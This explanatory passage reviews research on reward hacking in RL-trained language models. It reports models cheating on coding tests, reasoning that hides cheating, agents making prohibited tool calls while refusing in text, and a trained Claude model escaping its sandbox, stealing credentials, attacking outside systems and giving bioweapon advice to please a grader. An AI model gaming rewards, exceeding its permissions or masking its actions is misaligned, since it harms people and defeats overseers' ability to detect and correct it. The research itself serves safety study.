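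In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two large open models on varied coding tasks without the documents, letting them discover the tricks for themselves. Both models learned to cheat, and some of this cheating carried over to unfamiliar tasks, mainly other coding tasks. Their scores on tests of wider misbehaviour stayed close to zero, although the same two models became broadly misaligned after SFT on harmful examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents may lead a model to treat cheating as one trait of a malicious character, but they also say that their training may have been too short or too narrow to produce broad misalignment.

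In Golechha and colleagues' runs, models trained with a KL penalty more often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, but they showed less misbehaviour beyond cheating than models trained without one. The evidence comes from a few pairs of runs, none repeated with different random seeds. If the result holds up, a penalty meant to keep the policy close to its starting point could also make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

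### Safety training on chat prompts

Yudelson and Ivanov report that three remedies worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, diverse RLHF safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed (inoculation prompting). The diversity of the prompts matters because RLHF on chats alone can correct a model's behaviour in chats without changing it in agent tasks, where the model uses tools and takes actions.

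The reason lies in the objective, which is an average over the training prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x p(x)\,J_x\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here p(x) is how often prompt x appears in training, and J_x is the penalised reward on that prompt. If p(x) is zero, the policy's behaviour on that prompt doesn't affect J. Suppose a model behaves badly in 30% of chats and 30% of agent tasks, and RLHF uses only chats. If good behaviour earns one point more reward than bad behaviour and β is 0.25, the optimal policy behaves badly in 0.8% of chats, but the objective doesn't determine the rate in agent tasks. That rate will probably change somewhat, and could fall a long way, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. An evaluation that uses only chats would show the improvement in chats, but not whether the rate in agent tasks had fallen.

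A model's actions can also contradict its words. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models as chatbots and as agents with tools, and describes cases in which an agent refused in its text but made the prohibited tool call anyway. A judge who read only the text would have marked these responses as safe.

Safety training on agent tasks can last even when a model is later trained for helpfulness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used 144 simulated tasks in which even legitimate requests carry risks, such as a careless action with a tool. The researchers trained models on such tasks, first for safety and then for helpfulness. After the second stage, 84% of the gain in safety remained, although the researchers had expected it to disappear. This supports including agent tasks in safety training,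 though it doesn't show what training on chats alone would have achieved.

### When no grader is in sight

A model may behave well in chats because it has learned good conduct, or because it has nothing to gain from misconduct there. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. At Anthropic, they trained a large Claude model on 80 production tasks they knew were open to cheating.

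In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning often referred to satisfying the grader or getting a high score. But the model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no harmful action would earn a high score. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of sabotage of research.

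This pattern fits reward-seeking much better than a general readiness to do harm. It also means ordinary behavioural tests would have missed the problem. The starting checkpoint never carried out unauthorised attacks, so the behaviour arose during this training. To separate the effect of cheating from the effect of a large amount of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to repeat the training on repaired tasks. The researchers also chose tasks they knew were faulty, though they think the result plausibly shows what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

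### How far this applies to ordinary RLHF

These results may well exaggerate the risk from ordinary RLHF. Of these experiments, only Wen and colleagues' question-answering runs and the critics' replication of them used PPO with a reward model trained on human judgments. The reward model in the original runs couldn't see the passage, and when the critics supplied it, PPO made the answers more accurate. The more alarming behaviour came from models that researchers had primed with documents or rewarded for passing tests. A chatbot trained on human preferences has no test files to overwrite, and when Yudelson and Ivanov removed the priming, almost all of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

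Part of this case is hard to answer because nobody has measured how often a well-run PPO pipeline produces such behaviour. But the conditions behind it are not unusual. Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback used to train and rank models comes from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each comparison, so real graders also miss evidence. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Developers also commonly train the same model with both RLHF and reinforcement learning on coding and agent tasks, so what it learns from a faulty test could affect how it responds to people.

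Engineered models can also give false reassurance, because a method that detects behaviour researchers have put into a model may miss similar behaviour produced by a flawed reward. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's activations and had identified deliberately planted faults in code almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own PPO model.
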